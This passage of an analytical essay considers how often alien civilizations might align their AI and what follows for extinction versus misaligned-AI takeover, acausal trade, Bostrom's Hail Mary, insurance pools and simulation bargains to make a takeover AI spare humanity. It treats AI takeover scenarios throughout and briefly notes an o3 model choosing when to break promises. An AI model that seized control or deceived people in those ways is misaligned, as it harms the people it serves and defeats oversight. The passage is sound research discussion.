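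An example with invented numbers shows why the copies matter. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be sparse or crowded. If it is sparse, nobody else would take our space, and if it is crowded, others would take 90% of it. A crowded universe has 20 times as many copies of humanity, but each can get only half as much space. Someone who counts all the copies therefore gives the crowded universe 10 times as much weight as the sparse one, and expects others to take

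(10 × 90% + 1 × 0%) / 11 ≈ 82%

Someone who counts only the effects of their own civilization gives the crowded universe half as much weight as the sparse one, because less space is at stake there. That person gets

(0.5 × 90% + 1 × 0%) / 1.5 = 30%

The real calculation also allows for the fact that exact copies of us must see an empty sky, which limits how crowded their surroundings can be. Riché accepts that the first claim mostly fails under pure causal decision theory, where the share that others would take is at most 50% on Cook's model and at most 1% on Finnveden's. He also notes that exact copies may not exist, for example if the universe is finite and its starting conditions could vary continuously. The 84% figure is therefore reasonable if one accepts this way of counting, but otherwise much too high.

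Even on Riché's assumptions, the 84% figure could be higher or lower. Earth should remain habitable for another one or two billion years, so a later species here might take humanity's place before any aliens arrived, which would raise the figure. But stars burn fuel while nobody is using them. Riché guesses that this would waste about 6% of what others could have recovered, which lowers the figure to 79%.

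Soares is more pessimistic about the delay. He writes that if the nearest aliens are 500 million light-years away, our death would leave a sphere of stars of about that radius "entirely wasted". That seems too strong, because aliens traveling at close to the speed of light could cross the sphere within about a billion years, and many of its stars would still have most of their fuel.

### Where the base rate comes in

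Riché compares the average alien civilization with humanity, so his figure for aliens already includes the chance that their AI is misaligned. It helps to separate that chance out. Let R be the share of our resources that others would take, r the base rate, and a the value of a value-preserving alien future, on a scale where a value-preserving human future is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth 0. Human extinction then leaves

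E = R × r × a

Extinction here means that intelligent life on Earth ends without leaving an AI that expands. If R is 84%, r is 2/3 and a is 0.5, extinction leaves 0.28. If r is only 0.1, with the same R and a, it leaves about 0.04.

| What happens on Earth | Value if the base rate is 2/3 | Value if the base rate is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A value-preserving AI expands | 1 | 1 |
| Extinction | 0.28 | 0.04 |
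| A misaligned AI takes over and stays at home | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| A misaligned AI takes over and expands | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero at any base rate because an expanding misaligned AI takes the space that aliens would have used. If most aliens succeed in aligning their own AI, our misaligned AI destroys their prospects as well as ours. If most of them fail, another misaligned AI would probably have taken the space anyway, so extinction and misalignment are almost equally bad.

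These values do not depend on whether any humans survive. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligence that takes over and creates a future worth almost nothing, but keeps humans alive the way we have kept giant pandas alive. That outcome would belong in one of the last two rows.

In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), the AI researcher and grantmaker Tyler John asked Riché whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much the same as letting other civilizations take over. Riché answered that aliens have a chance of aligning their AI, while with a misaligned AI that chance is already gone, and he called releasing one "strongly negative". His argument holds only if the base rate is well above zero. If it were zero, all the expanding civilizations would be misaligned AIs, and one more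 from Earth would make little difference.

Strictly, r in the formula should be the resource-weighted base rate. If r is the 53% from the earlier example rather than 67%, extinction would leave 0.22 instead of 0.28.

### Comparing work on survival with work on alignment

Suppose Earth's intelligent life has a chance s of lasting until it builds superintelligence, and a chance p of aligning it. If misaligned AI always expands, the expected value of the future is

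s × p + (1 − s) × E

Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (p − E), and raising the chance of alignment by the same amount adds 0.01 × s. The table assumes that s is 95% and p is 50%. The value for s is cautious, because the philosopher Will MacAskill said at Tremlett's symposium that the chance of passing a point of no return for extinction this century might be 1% to 5%.

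| | One more point of survival | One more point of alignment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aliens within reach | 0.0050 | 0.0095 | 1.9 |
| Base rate of 0.1 | 0.0046 | 0.0095 | 2.1 |
| Base rate of 2/3 | 0.0022 | 0.0095 | 4.3 |

A high base rate more than halves the long-run stakes of survival and leaves those of alignment unchanged. That would make work against pandemics and nuclear war less valuable relative to work on alignment, although the ratios don't measure how hard it would be to raise the probability of survival or alignment by a percentage point.

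The argument also leaves out everyone alive today. MacAskill noted that the US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, a cut of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that killed all Americans would be worth over $1 trillion. That value doesn't depend on what happens in distant galaxies, so the base rate has no effect on it.

The formula gives a strange result for people who are pessimistic about humanity and optimistic about aliens. If p is 10% and the base rate is 2/3, building superintelligence is worth 0.10 and extinction is worth 0.28. This is not a reason to welcome extinction, because the comparison leaves out the deaths of eight billion people and the option of not building superintelligence until p is higher. Humanity would lose very little space by waiting. Even if it waited forever and never left the solar system, it would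 leave the same 0.28 to others and its people would still be alive. For someone with these views, a high base rate strengthens the case for delaying AI, because haste could deprive other species of their future too.

It also gives people a reason to care what a misaligned AI does after it takes over. According to the first table, one that stays at home leaves 0.28 more than one that expands. One proposal is to train early AI systems to want to stay out of space, and to remove that preference later if they prove trustworthy. But developers who have failed to give an AI the goals they wanted may fail to give it this one too.

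The benefit would also be smaller than it looks, because the training matters only if alignment has failed on Earth, and that failure would be evidence that other civilizations are more likely to fail too. In the three-level model, a human failure lowers the expected base rate from 45% to 31%, which reduces what a stay-at-home AI leaves to others from 0.19 to 0.13.

### Would aliens use the space as well as we would?

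Riché's second claim starts from the mediocrity principle. *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, a post from his series, adds that we know very little about how a species' traits affect the value of what its descendants do over billions of years. So we would need to find something very unusual about humanity before expecting its future to be much better or worse than average.

In the formula's terms, he is saying that r × a is about equal to p. Someone can agree and still think that alien values are much worse than ours. If a is 0.5 and the base rate r is 2/3, then r × a is 1/3, so the claim is right for someone who gives humanity a one-in-three chance of aligning its AI. For someone who gives humanity a 10% chance, the claim rates humanity too highly.

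John found the claim implausible because people can steer humanity's future toward what they think best but have no control over aliens. Riché replied that he was comparing expected values, not control. MacAskill's version of the objection is harder to answer. If our efforts can change the value of humanity's future, he asked, which of its possible values should we assign to aliens? He thought we should ask instead whether humanity's prospects are better or worse than a randomly chosen civilization's.

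Riché answered that the problem is small as long as our efforts change the value by less than about 1%. But if they changed it that little, alignment work, which he wants people to give more weight, would not be worth much either. He did allow that the difference could be large for whoever chooses the values of the first superintelligence, and his argument is mostly about those people.

Soares thinks that who gets the space matters a great deal. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, the essay that contains his one-third estimate, he compares four kinds of future, from best to worst:

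1. A superintelligence carries out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.
2. Humans run the future without superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence carries out what a random alien species would want on reflection.
4. A misaligned AI runs the future.

His "vague intuition" is that value drops a lot at each step. He is less sure about the drop from humans to aliens than about the others, but sure enough to conclude that we shouldn't destroy ourselves and hope aliens make good use of the space.

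Soares puts aliens above misaligned AI because evolution shaped both them and us. He suggests that humans came to care about strangers because success depended on cooperating with more than close relatives, our ancestors were not clever enough to work out what each kind act would gain them, and evolution had no time to narrow their sympathies again. Some other species may have met these conditions. AI developers select for performance on tasks, a very different process, so he expects the resulting AI to have less in common with us.

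Consciousness widens the gap. Soares gives odds of one to two or one to three that many advanced alien species are conscious, but he thinks there is about a 90% chance that fewer than one in a hundred randomly produced superintelligences would be conscious. He admits that sharing some of our concerns could make aliens worse, since an alien that cares about suffering might want more of it, but he guesses that the overlap helps on balance.

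### Changing the value of an alien future

The 0.5 in the formula reflects both a value judgment and a guess about aliens. Someone who thinks what matters is that makers get what they want, whoever they are, should use 1. Soares would use a much lower number, because he judges alien futures by humanity's more generous values, such as concern for every being that can suffer, and doesn't expect most aliens to share them. The table keeps R at 84% and the value of misaligned AI at 0.

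| Value of a value-preserving alien future | Extinction leaves, base rate 2/3 | Extinction leaves, base rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| −0.2 | −0.11 | −0.02 |

In the top row, the base rate changes the value left after extinction by almost half the value of a good human future. In the fourth row it hardly matters, because even aliens who succeed produce very little that we would value. If each of Soares's steps is a tenfold drop, a value-preserving alien future is worth 0.01 of a good human future and a misaligned one 0.001. With a base rate of 2/3, extinction then leaves 0.006, about six times what an expanding misaligned AI would leave, but both outcomes lose more than 99% of the value. People who accept drops that large should treat extinction and misalignment as nearly equal disasters whatever the base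 rate is.

The last row covers species like the reef-dwellers who drown their slow singers. If most aliens were like that, a high base rate would make human extinction worse, because the species that took our space would faithfully spread their cruelties. An AI that filled the same space with loudspeakers would be less bad. Soares thinks such cases are fairly rare, though he bases this on a single species.

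The share that others would take matters just as much as their values. In a comment on Tremlett's *Announcing* (2025), Greenblatt tested the debate's definition of extinction with a case in which misaligned AIs take over but keep most humans alive. He supposed that aliens or their AIs had about a 50% chance of being able to settle most of our space, and that they shared our preferences much more than Earth's AIs did. On those assumptions, the takeover was somewhat worse than the loss of all life on Earth. In the main example, extinction leaves 0.17 if R is 50% instead of 84%, and 0.21 if R is 64%, Finnveden's figure. If R is 1%, which Finnveden's model allows under causal decision theory, extinction leaves about 0.003, and the base rate no longer matters for human priorities.

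### If misaligned AI is worth something

Some people would assign misaligned AI more than zero value. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects such AIs to be conscious and to share human social and moral concepts, and he would be happy to give them some control of the future. Unlike aliens, after all, they learn from human data. Soares's argument from evolution is weaker against AI trained this way than against the task-trained AI he had in mind.

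However, an AI can understand a concept without caring about what it refers to. The o3 model in an earlier section understood promises well enough to choose when to break them. If an AI has taken over against its developers' wishes, its training has failed in some important way, so its values are probably worse than those of a typical AI trained on the same text.

In one online exchange about this, a participant guessed that aliens would produce 50% to 90% as much value as humans, and AIs that took over 10% to 30%. Taking the middle of each range, and treating the first as the value of a value-preserving alien future, extinction leaves

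0.84 × (2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.45

if the base rate is 2/3, compared with 0.2 for a misaligned AI from Earth. If the base rate is 0.1, extinction leaves 0.21, which is practically the same as 0.2.

An AI takeover can even be better than extinction if learning from human records makes Earth's misaligned AI better than other species' misaligned AI. Suppose ours is worth 0.3, theirs is worth nothing, and a value-preserving alien future is worth 0.5 as before. A takeover on Earth leaves a value of 0.3, while extinction leaves 0.28 if the base rate is 2/3 and 0.04 if it is 0.1.

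## What a base rate would mean for bargains with distant civilizations

So far this report has treated other civilizations mostly as competitors for space. Some philosophers and AI researchers think civilizations could also bargain with each other, even if no signal will ever travel between them. Whether anyone would give up resources to protect humanity from its own misaligned AI depends partly on how many other AI transitions went well.

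### Acausal trade step by step

Suppose the reef AI turned out well. Its makers would like copies of their songs to exist everywhere, including regions their ships cannot reach. An AI in one of those regions wants as many digits of pi as possible calculated, and does not mind where. Each could do the other a favor using few of its own resources.

1. The reef AI infers from physics and biology that an AI like this probably exists.
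2. It works out what that AI wants and how it makes decisions.
3. It concludes that the pi AI, which is reasoning about the reef AI in the same way, will store the songs only if it predicts that the reef AI will calculate some pi.
4. The reef AI therefore calculates some pi, and never finds out whether the songs were stored.

The calculation is worth doing if p × V is greater than C, where V is the value of the stored songs and C is the value of the resources the calculation uses. p is the probability that the songs are stored if the reef AI does its part, minus the probability that they are stored if it doesn't. If V is 20 times C, p has to be above 5%.

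Under causal decision theory, p is zero because nothing the reef AI does can affect the pi AI. Evidential decision theory allows p to be higher, since the reef AI's choice is evidence about what others predicted and did. Johannes Treutlein gives the standard example in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023). In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player facing an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to choose as it does, so it should cooperate. Some versions of causal decision theory also recommend cooperating in this case.

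Nobody knows whether most powerful AIs would reason this way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a decision theory can recommend such cooperation without making its followers more likely to acquire resources.

A misaligned AI can trade as well as an aligned one. Even if the pi AI killed its makers, the reef AI could still trade with it. A low base rate therefore need not mean less trade, but more of that trade would serve goals no makers wanted. Fewer civilizations would also be willing to use any resources to rescue makers like us.

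### Cooperating with aliens nobody has identified

In a large enough universe, many civilizations reason much as we do. If we give some weight to their goals, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies on this evidence, so it does not require anyone to predict what a particular partner will do.

Lukas Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* (2023) distinguishes evolved aliens from misaligned AIs. A value-preserving AI belongs with the aliens because it has its makers' goals. Our choices are probably better evidence about what evolved aliens do than about what misaligned AIs do, because the aliens' minds and situations are more like ours. Finnveden would be surprised if ECL told us to give the values of a random alien or a random misaligned AI more than half the weight of our own.

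Here is an example of how the base rate matters. Suppose our cooperating is evidence that value-preserving civilizations devote an extra 1% of their resources to other civilizations' goals, but that misaligned AIs devote only an extra 0.1%. If r is the resource-weighted base rate, the extra share of all resources is

r × 1% + (1 − r) × 0.1%

That is 0.7% if r is 2/3 and 0.19% if r is 0.1.

Finnveden expects ECL to have modest effects on human priorities. It makes extinction slightly less bad, because aliens would get some of the space, and may make an AI takeover slightly less bad too, so the two adjustments partly cancel. He expects a bigger effect on efforts to ensure that even a misaligned AI from Earth would treat alien civilizations well, which ECL could make 1.5 to 10 times as valuable.

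Learning about distant civilizations also has an odd drawback for people who follow evidential decision theory. They can influence only what they have not yet found out, so knowing for certain how others had acted would end their influence over those actions. Finnveden suggests that it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these subjects until they and we are more competent.

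### Bostrom's Hail Mary

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a fallback plan, the "Hail Mary", for makers who can't work out in time how to give an AI the values they want. They also give the AI a simple goal that it can't achieve alone but that distant AIs can help with using few resources. Those AIs can then gain influence over it by helping, and a few might use that influence to help its makers.

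In his example, the AI wants distant AIs to build a "cookie", which could be a particular one-megabyte file. The recipe has to be easy for the makers to program and for a superintelligence to guess, but hard for another civilization at our level to find. A superintelligence wouldn't need to guess right the first time, because it could easily make a septillion attempts if each took no more resources than a floppy disk.

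When the AI's main goal has a positive value U₁, its total utility is

U = U₁ × (1 + γ × U₂)

plus a tiny term that matters only when U₁ is near zero. U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that build a cookie, and γ sets how much the AI cares about cookies.

Suppose an AI's makers intended U₁ to be human values but it came out as paperclips, and the AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies. Bostrom sets γ at 0.1 and says the AI would give up as many as 10⁹ galaxies to persuade 1% of alien AIs to build a cookie. He assumes that the alien AIs capture only 1% of this surplus, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values get 1% of the weight within that group. Under these assumptions, humanity gets a thousand galaxies.

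The first step seems to be wrong by a factor of ten. Raising U₂ from 0 to 0.01 multiplies the AI's utility by

1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.001

so the AI should give up at most about a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10⁸. The three factors of 1% then leave a hundred galaxies. Bostrom's 10⁹ would be right if γ were 1. His conclusion survives the correction, because a hundred galaxies are still far more than humanity needs to stay alive.

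The base rate q affects the share of alien AIs with human-friendly values. Suppose all such AIs preserved their makers' values, and one in 50 of the AIs that did so cares about strangers like us. Humanity then gets 200 × q galaxies, which is 133 if q is 2/3 and 20 if q is 0.1. The base rate should not be weighted by territory here, because U₂ counts each AI once, however much space it controls.

The plan has other problems. If many AIs want cookies, the cookies may get built anyway, and our AI would have no reason to give anything in return. Bostrom's remedy is to count only cookies built specifically to trade with our AI. If too many AIs build them, each one's share of the influence shrinks until it is barely worth the resources needed to build a cookie, so he would also count only the nearest cookies. Both remedies complicate a goal that was chosen for its simplicity. The plan also assumes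 that makers who have failed to install one goal can install another. That is plausible if they write goals as formulas, but less so if they train an AI the way companies train language models today.

### Filters for finding the successes

Bostrom suggests using "filters" to decide which alien AIs' cookies count. One filter would exclude any AI that another superintelligence created, since otherwise an alien AI could gain influence by copying itself.

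Other filters would select for AIs that are likely to be friendly. Makers who could program a test for human-friendly values would hardly need a fallback, so Bostrom looks for simpler clues. An AI that began as a brain emulation might be friendlier than one produced by simulated evolution, though he offers this only as an illustration. A filter could also use signs that the makers were competent or benevolent, or the time they took to get from some historical milestone to AI.

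The last idea would suit someone who thinks that slow developers do better. In the first section's example, 10% of the 200 species that race succeed, compared with 55% of the 400 that go slowly. Suppose a filter lets through 90% of the slow species and 20% of the racers. That leaves 360 slow species, of which 198 succeed, and 40 racers, of which 4 succeed. The share of successes rises from 40% to 202/400, or about 51%. A perfect filter for slow species would raise it only to 55%.

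Defining the cookie as a file of the makers' own genome would fail completely as a filter, though makers might hope that only AIs built by very similar species could guess it. In a small universe, probably nobody else has that genome. If the universe is large enough to contain some human-like species elsewhere, nearly every possible genome is also a cookie that some AI wants. A distant AI could then build almost any genome file and find an AI that wants it, so the file would not pick out AIs from human-like species.

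### An insurance pool for civilizations

Soares and Greenblatt discussed a different kind of bargain in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Each civilization in a pool pledges to give a small share of its resources if it succeeds in aligning its AI. The civilizations that succeed work out which members failed but would have kept the pledge if they had succeeded. They then reward those members' misaligned AIs, for example by making paperclips for them, on condition that the AIs spare their makers.

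Soares summarized the terms. Each success pays a millionth of its resources, one civilization in a thousand succeeds, and distance, fees and a margin to attract the AI reduce the payment by another factor of 1,000. Each failed civilization gets about a trillionth of what its AI controls. In general the share is

premium × q / (1 − q) / costs

where q is the success rate within the pool. To put this in stars, suppose each AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies of 10¹¹ stars.

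| Success rate in the pool | Share for each failed civilization | In stars |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2 billionths | 20 trillion |
| 30% | 0.4 billionths | 4 trillion |
| One in a thousand | 1 trillionth | 10 billion |
| One in a million | 1 quadrillionth | 10 million |
| One in 40 billion trillion (75 coin flips) | Almost nothing | Less than a billionth of a star |

If just one in ten trillion civilizations preserved its values through the transition to AI, that would be enough for the successful ones to trade for a star for each one that failed. People who want only a planet on which humanity can survive therefore need to know whether the base rate could be practically zero among civilizations like ours, but not whether it is 1/3 or 2/3.

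Soares thinks similar civilizations may fail together. If they do, pooling with other civilizations that look as doomed as we do would help little more than pooling with other branches of human history since the last ice age.

Greenblatt took Soares's estimate of the risk of takeover to be about 85% and argued that even someone that pessimistic should not expect more than 99.9% of similar civilizations to fail. Whether this is right depends on what the 85% means.

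| Why the risk is 85% | If humanity fails, chance that others in a large pool succeeded |
|---|---|
| Each civilization runs its own 85% risk | Nearly 100% |
| There is a 50% chance that all must fail, and otherwise each runs a 70% risk | 41% |
| There is an 85% chance that all fail, and otherwise all succeed | 0% |

In the middle row, humanity fails with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%, and others can help in 0.35/0.85, or about 41%, of those cases. Greenblatt seems right that the last row is too extreme, because civilizations that look alike from here probably differ in ways that matter. But the middle row's assumptions are reasonable, and under them the insurance fails more often than it works.

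### Why a competent civilization might refuse

Even if some civilizations succeed, they may find better uses for their resources. Soares imagines one whose history included a small group of rogues who might have launched an AI too early. That civilization would want to protect the versions of itself in which the rogues did so, and it could work out fairly precisely what their AI wanted. He also thinks competent civilizations would distrust a policy that holds only if applicants ignore their own competence, which he compares to a contract that is void if anyone reads the fine print.

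Greenblatt replied that the pool doesn't need members more competent than us. Its members would all look about as capable as humanity does now, and humanity might turn out to be one of the contributors. The people or AIs in charge of a successful future could settle the details, so nobody has to do that today.

Another participant added that an advanced AI, not present-day humans, would carry out the bargain, and that it could honor the odds as they stood before anyone knew which civilizations would succeed. A civilization that once seemed to have a 15% chance of success would then still have something to offer, even if its failure was inevitable. That would considerably weaken the correlation problem, but only if powerful AIs are willing to bargain on odds they know are out of date. Soares doubts that they would be, because a civilization's competence is closely tied to how it reasons.

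Civilizations offering a bargain must also work out which AIs to bargain with, since a misaligned AI that wants gold obelisks won't spare anyone in exchange for paperclips. Each yes-or-no fact that they can't determine doubles the number of AIs they may have to compensate. If one transition in a thousand succeeds, 33 such facts would reduce the offer from 10 billion stars to about one.

Civilizations that kept their values through the transition to AI might still pay for something that harms humans. Soares worries that aliens would pay for each human to receive freedom and a budget of wishes, which many people might not survive. He expects that a misaligned AI would be more likely to store its makers' brain states and sell them to nearby aliens, whose reasons for buying could be kind or very strange.

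By the end, Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than insurance to save humanity. His wild guess was that insurance had about a 35% chance of mattering under his own view of the risk and 20% under Soares's. The participant who wanted to use the earlier odds guessed that insurance would save humanity in about 30% of the cases where nothing requiring fewer resources did.

### Paying with simulations

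*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes a way to reward an AI for sparing people without knowing which AI took over. A successful civilization simulates many worlds on the verge of building AI. If a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world and spares the people in it, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it harms them, it gets at most a server to run on.

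A newly powerful AI on Earth would not know whether it was in such a simulation. Sparing humanity costs it one planet if its world is real and earns ten if it is not. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare us if it thinks the chance of being simulated is above 1/11. If a share q of civilizations succeed and each simulates n takeovers, that chance is

q × n / (q × n + 1 − q)

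At a base rate of 1/2, two simulations per successful civilization give an AI a 2/3 chance of being in a simulation. At a base rate of 1/1,000, each successful civilization has to run 100 simulations and give away 1,000 planets, about one for every civilization that failed.

Soares raised another form of his objection about identifying the AI. The simulators can invent enormous numbers of plausible AIs, but only a few of those would arise in real history, so he thinks a real AI would be confident that it was real. Matolcsi replied that a young AI can't tell which histories are real any better than the simulators can. They agreed in principle to bet $100 on whose side judges would take. They disagree partly about how an AI should reason when it can't calculate which histories are likely, and Soares conceded that nobody has a good theory of that.

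Matolcsi acknowledges that the planets given to simulated AIs in exchange for rescue could have held people, so those who care only about the total amount of good in the universe may see it as a bad deal. He would accept the deal anyway, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

### A chain of civilizations passing control along

In 2018 Paul Christiano asked which AIs would be acceptable successors to humanity even if unaligned with it. One of his examples was a simulated species that had evolved much as we did. Makers facing a 10% chance of extinction might hand their world to that species instead of risking building their own AI. If every civilization did this, each would give up its own world but receive another elsewhere. To keep selfish civilizations from taking advantage, the makers would hand over control only to a species that would have done the same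 for others.

One reader suggested treating the civilizations as a chain. Each civilization has some chance of passing control to another and some chance of ending the chain, either well, by aligning an AI, or badly, for example by going extinct. If all have the same chances, with a for a good ending, d for a bad one and h for a handover, the share of chains that end well is

a + h × a + h² × a + … = a / (1 − h) = a / (a + d)

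Suppose half of civilizations discover that they have an 80% chance of aligning their AI, and the other half discover that they have a 20% chance. If all of them gamble, 50% succeed. Suppose instead that the half with the worse odds hand control to another civilization, which faces the same distribution of odds and follows the same rule. Then 40% of civilizations align their AI, 10% try and fail, and 50% pass control on, so 80% of chains end well. If a tenth of the handovers go wrong, that share falls to 40/55, or 73%.

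The gain comes entirely from civilizations knowing when their odds are poor. If every civilization had a 50% chance of aligning its AI and half of them passed control on at random, a and d would both be 25%, and half of the chains would end well, as before. Handing control to a civilization that gambles whatever its odds also gains nothing. The reader therefore suggested looking for a group of civilizations that are easy to recognize, have some chance of aligning their AI, and mostly pass control to one another when they can't.

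Recognizing them may be the hardest part. To see what a simulated civilization would do, the makers would also have to simulate its simulations of others, and would soon run out of computing power. They could try to predict its behavior from partial simulations, but the reader thought this might be about as hard as alignment. Christiano was more optimistic, since anyone able to rerun evolution could test the species under many conditions.

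A chain that ends well gives the last civilization what it values, which may differ from what the first civilization valued. The result could still count as a success for the first if, on reflection, the first would accept it. Christiano guessed that choosing good successors could recover about 25% of the value lost by building unaligned AI, though he said more thought might move that figure to 0% or above 90%. He still much preferred aligned AI, because it leaves its makers time to reconsider.

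### Whose norms would a cosmic host have?

Bostrom's 2024 draft, cited earlier on the timing of AI, suggests that powerful beings elsewhere may already have rules for newcomers. He calls these beings the cosmic host, meaning the entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be old civilizations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks humanity may have both moral and practical reasons to build an AI that respects their norms.

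If the host consists mostly of misaligned AIs, those norms could be hostile to alignment. Bostrom raises the possibility that nearly all alignment failures, in every civilization, produce AIs with the same goal. Those AIs might then want humanity's attempt at alignment to fail too, because failure would produce another AI with their goal.

If failures instead produce many competing goals, the host may prefer that we succeed. An AI that wants unlimited resources for some other goal is hard to coexist with, but human values are fairly easy to satisfy. Most of us would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Bostrom thinks the host may care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about its goals.

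Two AIs can also have goals that sound the same but conflict. If each misaligned AI wants a high reward for itself, one AI's reward does nothing for the others. So even if the reward-seeking seen in Earth's models were universal, it would not make misaligned AIs natural allies.

So whose norms would dominate depends on both the base rate and how widely the misaligned AIs' goals vary. Suppose the resource-weighted base rate is 18%, as in one of the first section's examples. If the misaligned AIs share a goal, they form a bloc with 82% of the resources. If they are evenly divided among a thousand goals, each goal has less than 0.1%, and the value-preserving civilizations could be the largest bloc if they agreed on something simple, such as leaving young species alone.

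A critic argued in 2026 that Bostrom's case depends on five assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it. The members of the host must be rational in some recognizable way, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the whole cosmos. Some of those preferences must give us reasons to follow them, and a superintelligence must be able to discover what they are. If each assumption had an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%.

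The critic doubts the first assumption because octopuses and dolphins are well adapted to their surroundings without reasoning as Bostrom's host would have to. The second is doubtful because messages between stars take so long, and acausal coordination works only between similar minds. Some civilizations may be dormant or not care what happens elsewhere. And if one member of the host can impose its wishes on everyone with almost no effort, those wishes are commands rather than norms.

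The critic gave several language models 30 moral dilemmas to explore whether AIs would converge on cosmic norms, along with written principles that treated a cosmic host as either unlikely or very likely. GPT-5.1 mostly chose to reduce suffering, Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favored human welfare, and Gemini 3 Pro was the most willing to side with the host when given the principles that treated it as very likely. These models are much weaker than a superintelligence, and their answers may reflect how their developers trained them. But if superintelligences also kept the leanings their makers gave them, AIs from different civilizations could reach different conclusions about what the host wants.
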